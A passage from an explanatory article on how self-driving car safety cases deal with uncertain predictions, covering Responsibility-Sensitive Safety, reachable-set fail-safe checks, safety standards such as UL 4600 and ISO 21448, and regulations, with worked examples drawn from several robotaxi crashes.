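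Operators say little in public about how their cars handle uncertain forecasts. Their recall filings describe the faulty behaviour and confirm that an update corrects it, but usually don't explain how the new software works. Waymo's statement on Santa Monica covers detection, braking and the comparison with a human driver, but not what the car assumed about people hidden behind the queue. We found no public statement by an operator that it uses calibrated bands to make decisions on the road. Some may do so, since companies keep most of their software secret.

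### Assuming reasonable behaviour

Calibrated bands are one possible basis for a safety case. Another is to state openly what the car may assume about other people, then prove that it will not cause a crash if they behave that way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed such a model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

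For a car following another vehicle, RSS requires a gap of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the vehicle in front. The formula supposes the worst: the vehicle in front brakes at up to B, while the car behind accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes, at b or harder.

Suppose both vehicles are moving at 13.8 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b = 5 metres per second squared. If the vehicle in front might brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car behind needs a gap of about 17 metres. If the assumed limit is 5, it needs only about 10. The proof is valid in both cases, so safety depends on who chooses the limit and how. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that such models should include, but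 does not specify their values.

RSS would probably have prevented the Cruise crash, provided the software applied it to the measured speed of the bus's rear section. The rule accounts for the vehicle ahead braking at any moment, so it works whether or not the software expected the bus to slow down. In Las Vegas, the software would have been correct to assume that the driver in the driveway would give way, but the same assumption could be dangerous when a driver pulls out. RSS therefore also requires a car to react to someone who wrongly takes the right of way, if it can do so without causing another crash.

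In Tempe, the software would have had to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to apply the right assumptions. RSS also has a rule for places with limited visibility, but its effect in Santa Monica would have depended on how fast the designers assumed a hidden child might run.

### Reachable sets with a way out

A safety case can also rest on a fail-safe manoeuvre checked against reachable sets, which cover everywhere that other road users could legally go. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff developed this approach in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). Before the car carries out a new plan, the software looks for a manoeuvre that branches off from it and brings the car to a safe state, such as a standstill outside a junction. The car may start the new plan only if this manoeuvre avoids collisions with the reachable sets. Otherwise, it continues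 with the last plan that passed and, if necessary, carries out that plan's fail-safe manoeuvre.

This partly solves the problem of planners that find no route, because the car always has a verified manoeuvre in reserve. It also doesn't depend on the most likely forecast being right. In Las Vegas, the set would have included both stopping and driving on.

The method fails when someone moves in a way the assumptions exclude, or when the state it treats as safe is not safe. Stopping would not have protected the motorcyclists behind Zoox's cars. In Tempe, assuming that an unknown object was stationary would have been as harmful with this method as it was in Uber's planner. If the software had assumed that any unknown object might move at 2 metres per second, the set would have grown by five metres in 2.5 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. The car could then have stopped for Herzberg,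 but it would also have slowed for a lot of signs and debris.

Hidden people make this trade-off harder. Suppose a child could run out at 2 metres per second from behind a parked vehicle one metre from the car's path. The car would have half a second to stop. Even if it braked without delay at 7 metres per second squared, it could stop in time only from 3.5 metres per second (about 8 miles per hour) or less. Driving past every parked car at that speed would be safe for children but very slow, so designers have to decide which hidden people to allow for. Physical limits can't guide that choice in the way recorded data could.

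### What standards and rules ask

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that a vehicle can cause when nothing in it has broken. Developers who follow it look for situations that their sensors or software cannot handle, including ones they haven't yet thought of. The pickup towed at an angle was presumably such a situation until December 2023. Coverage measured on ordinary recordings would have been poor evidence that Waymo had found it.

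UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, calls for a complete safety case that covers, among other topics, the prediction of other road users' behavior. Developers choose the method, so calibrated bands would be acceptable if the argument for them was sound. The standard also calls for indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true once vehicles are in use.

Coverage could serve as one of these indicators. Zoox could have claimed that its band would contain 95 per cent of cars creeping out of driveways, and then counted the misses. If the claim were true, ten or more misses in 100 encounters would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. If the real miss rate had doubled to 10 per cent, ten or more misses would occur about 55 per cent of the time. Such an indicator can detect a gradual problem across a fleet, but would probably be too slow to catch a failure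 as rare as the towed pickup.

Binding rules tend to specify behaviour instead of coverage. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it if the time left before impact is more than w/12 + 0.35 seconds, where w is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a difference of 10 metres per second, that is about 1.2 seconds. The requirement applies only if the sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. Like RSS, the rule separates the cut-ins a car has to handle from those it may not be able to, but doesn't assign a probability to either.

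Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the broader goal that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company could use calibrated bands to work towards this goal, but their coverage alone would not show that the company had met it.

In the United States, much of the federal oversight in these cases came after a crash, through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment, which was then voluntary, before testing on public roads, and that the agency evaluate whether the safeguards were adequate. Regulators could use that evaluation to ask, before a crash, what a car does when its software keeps changing how it classifies an object.
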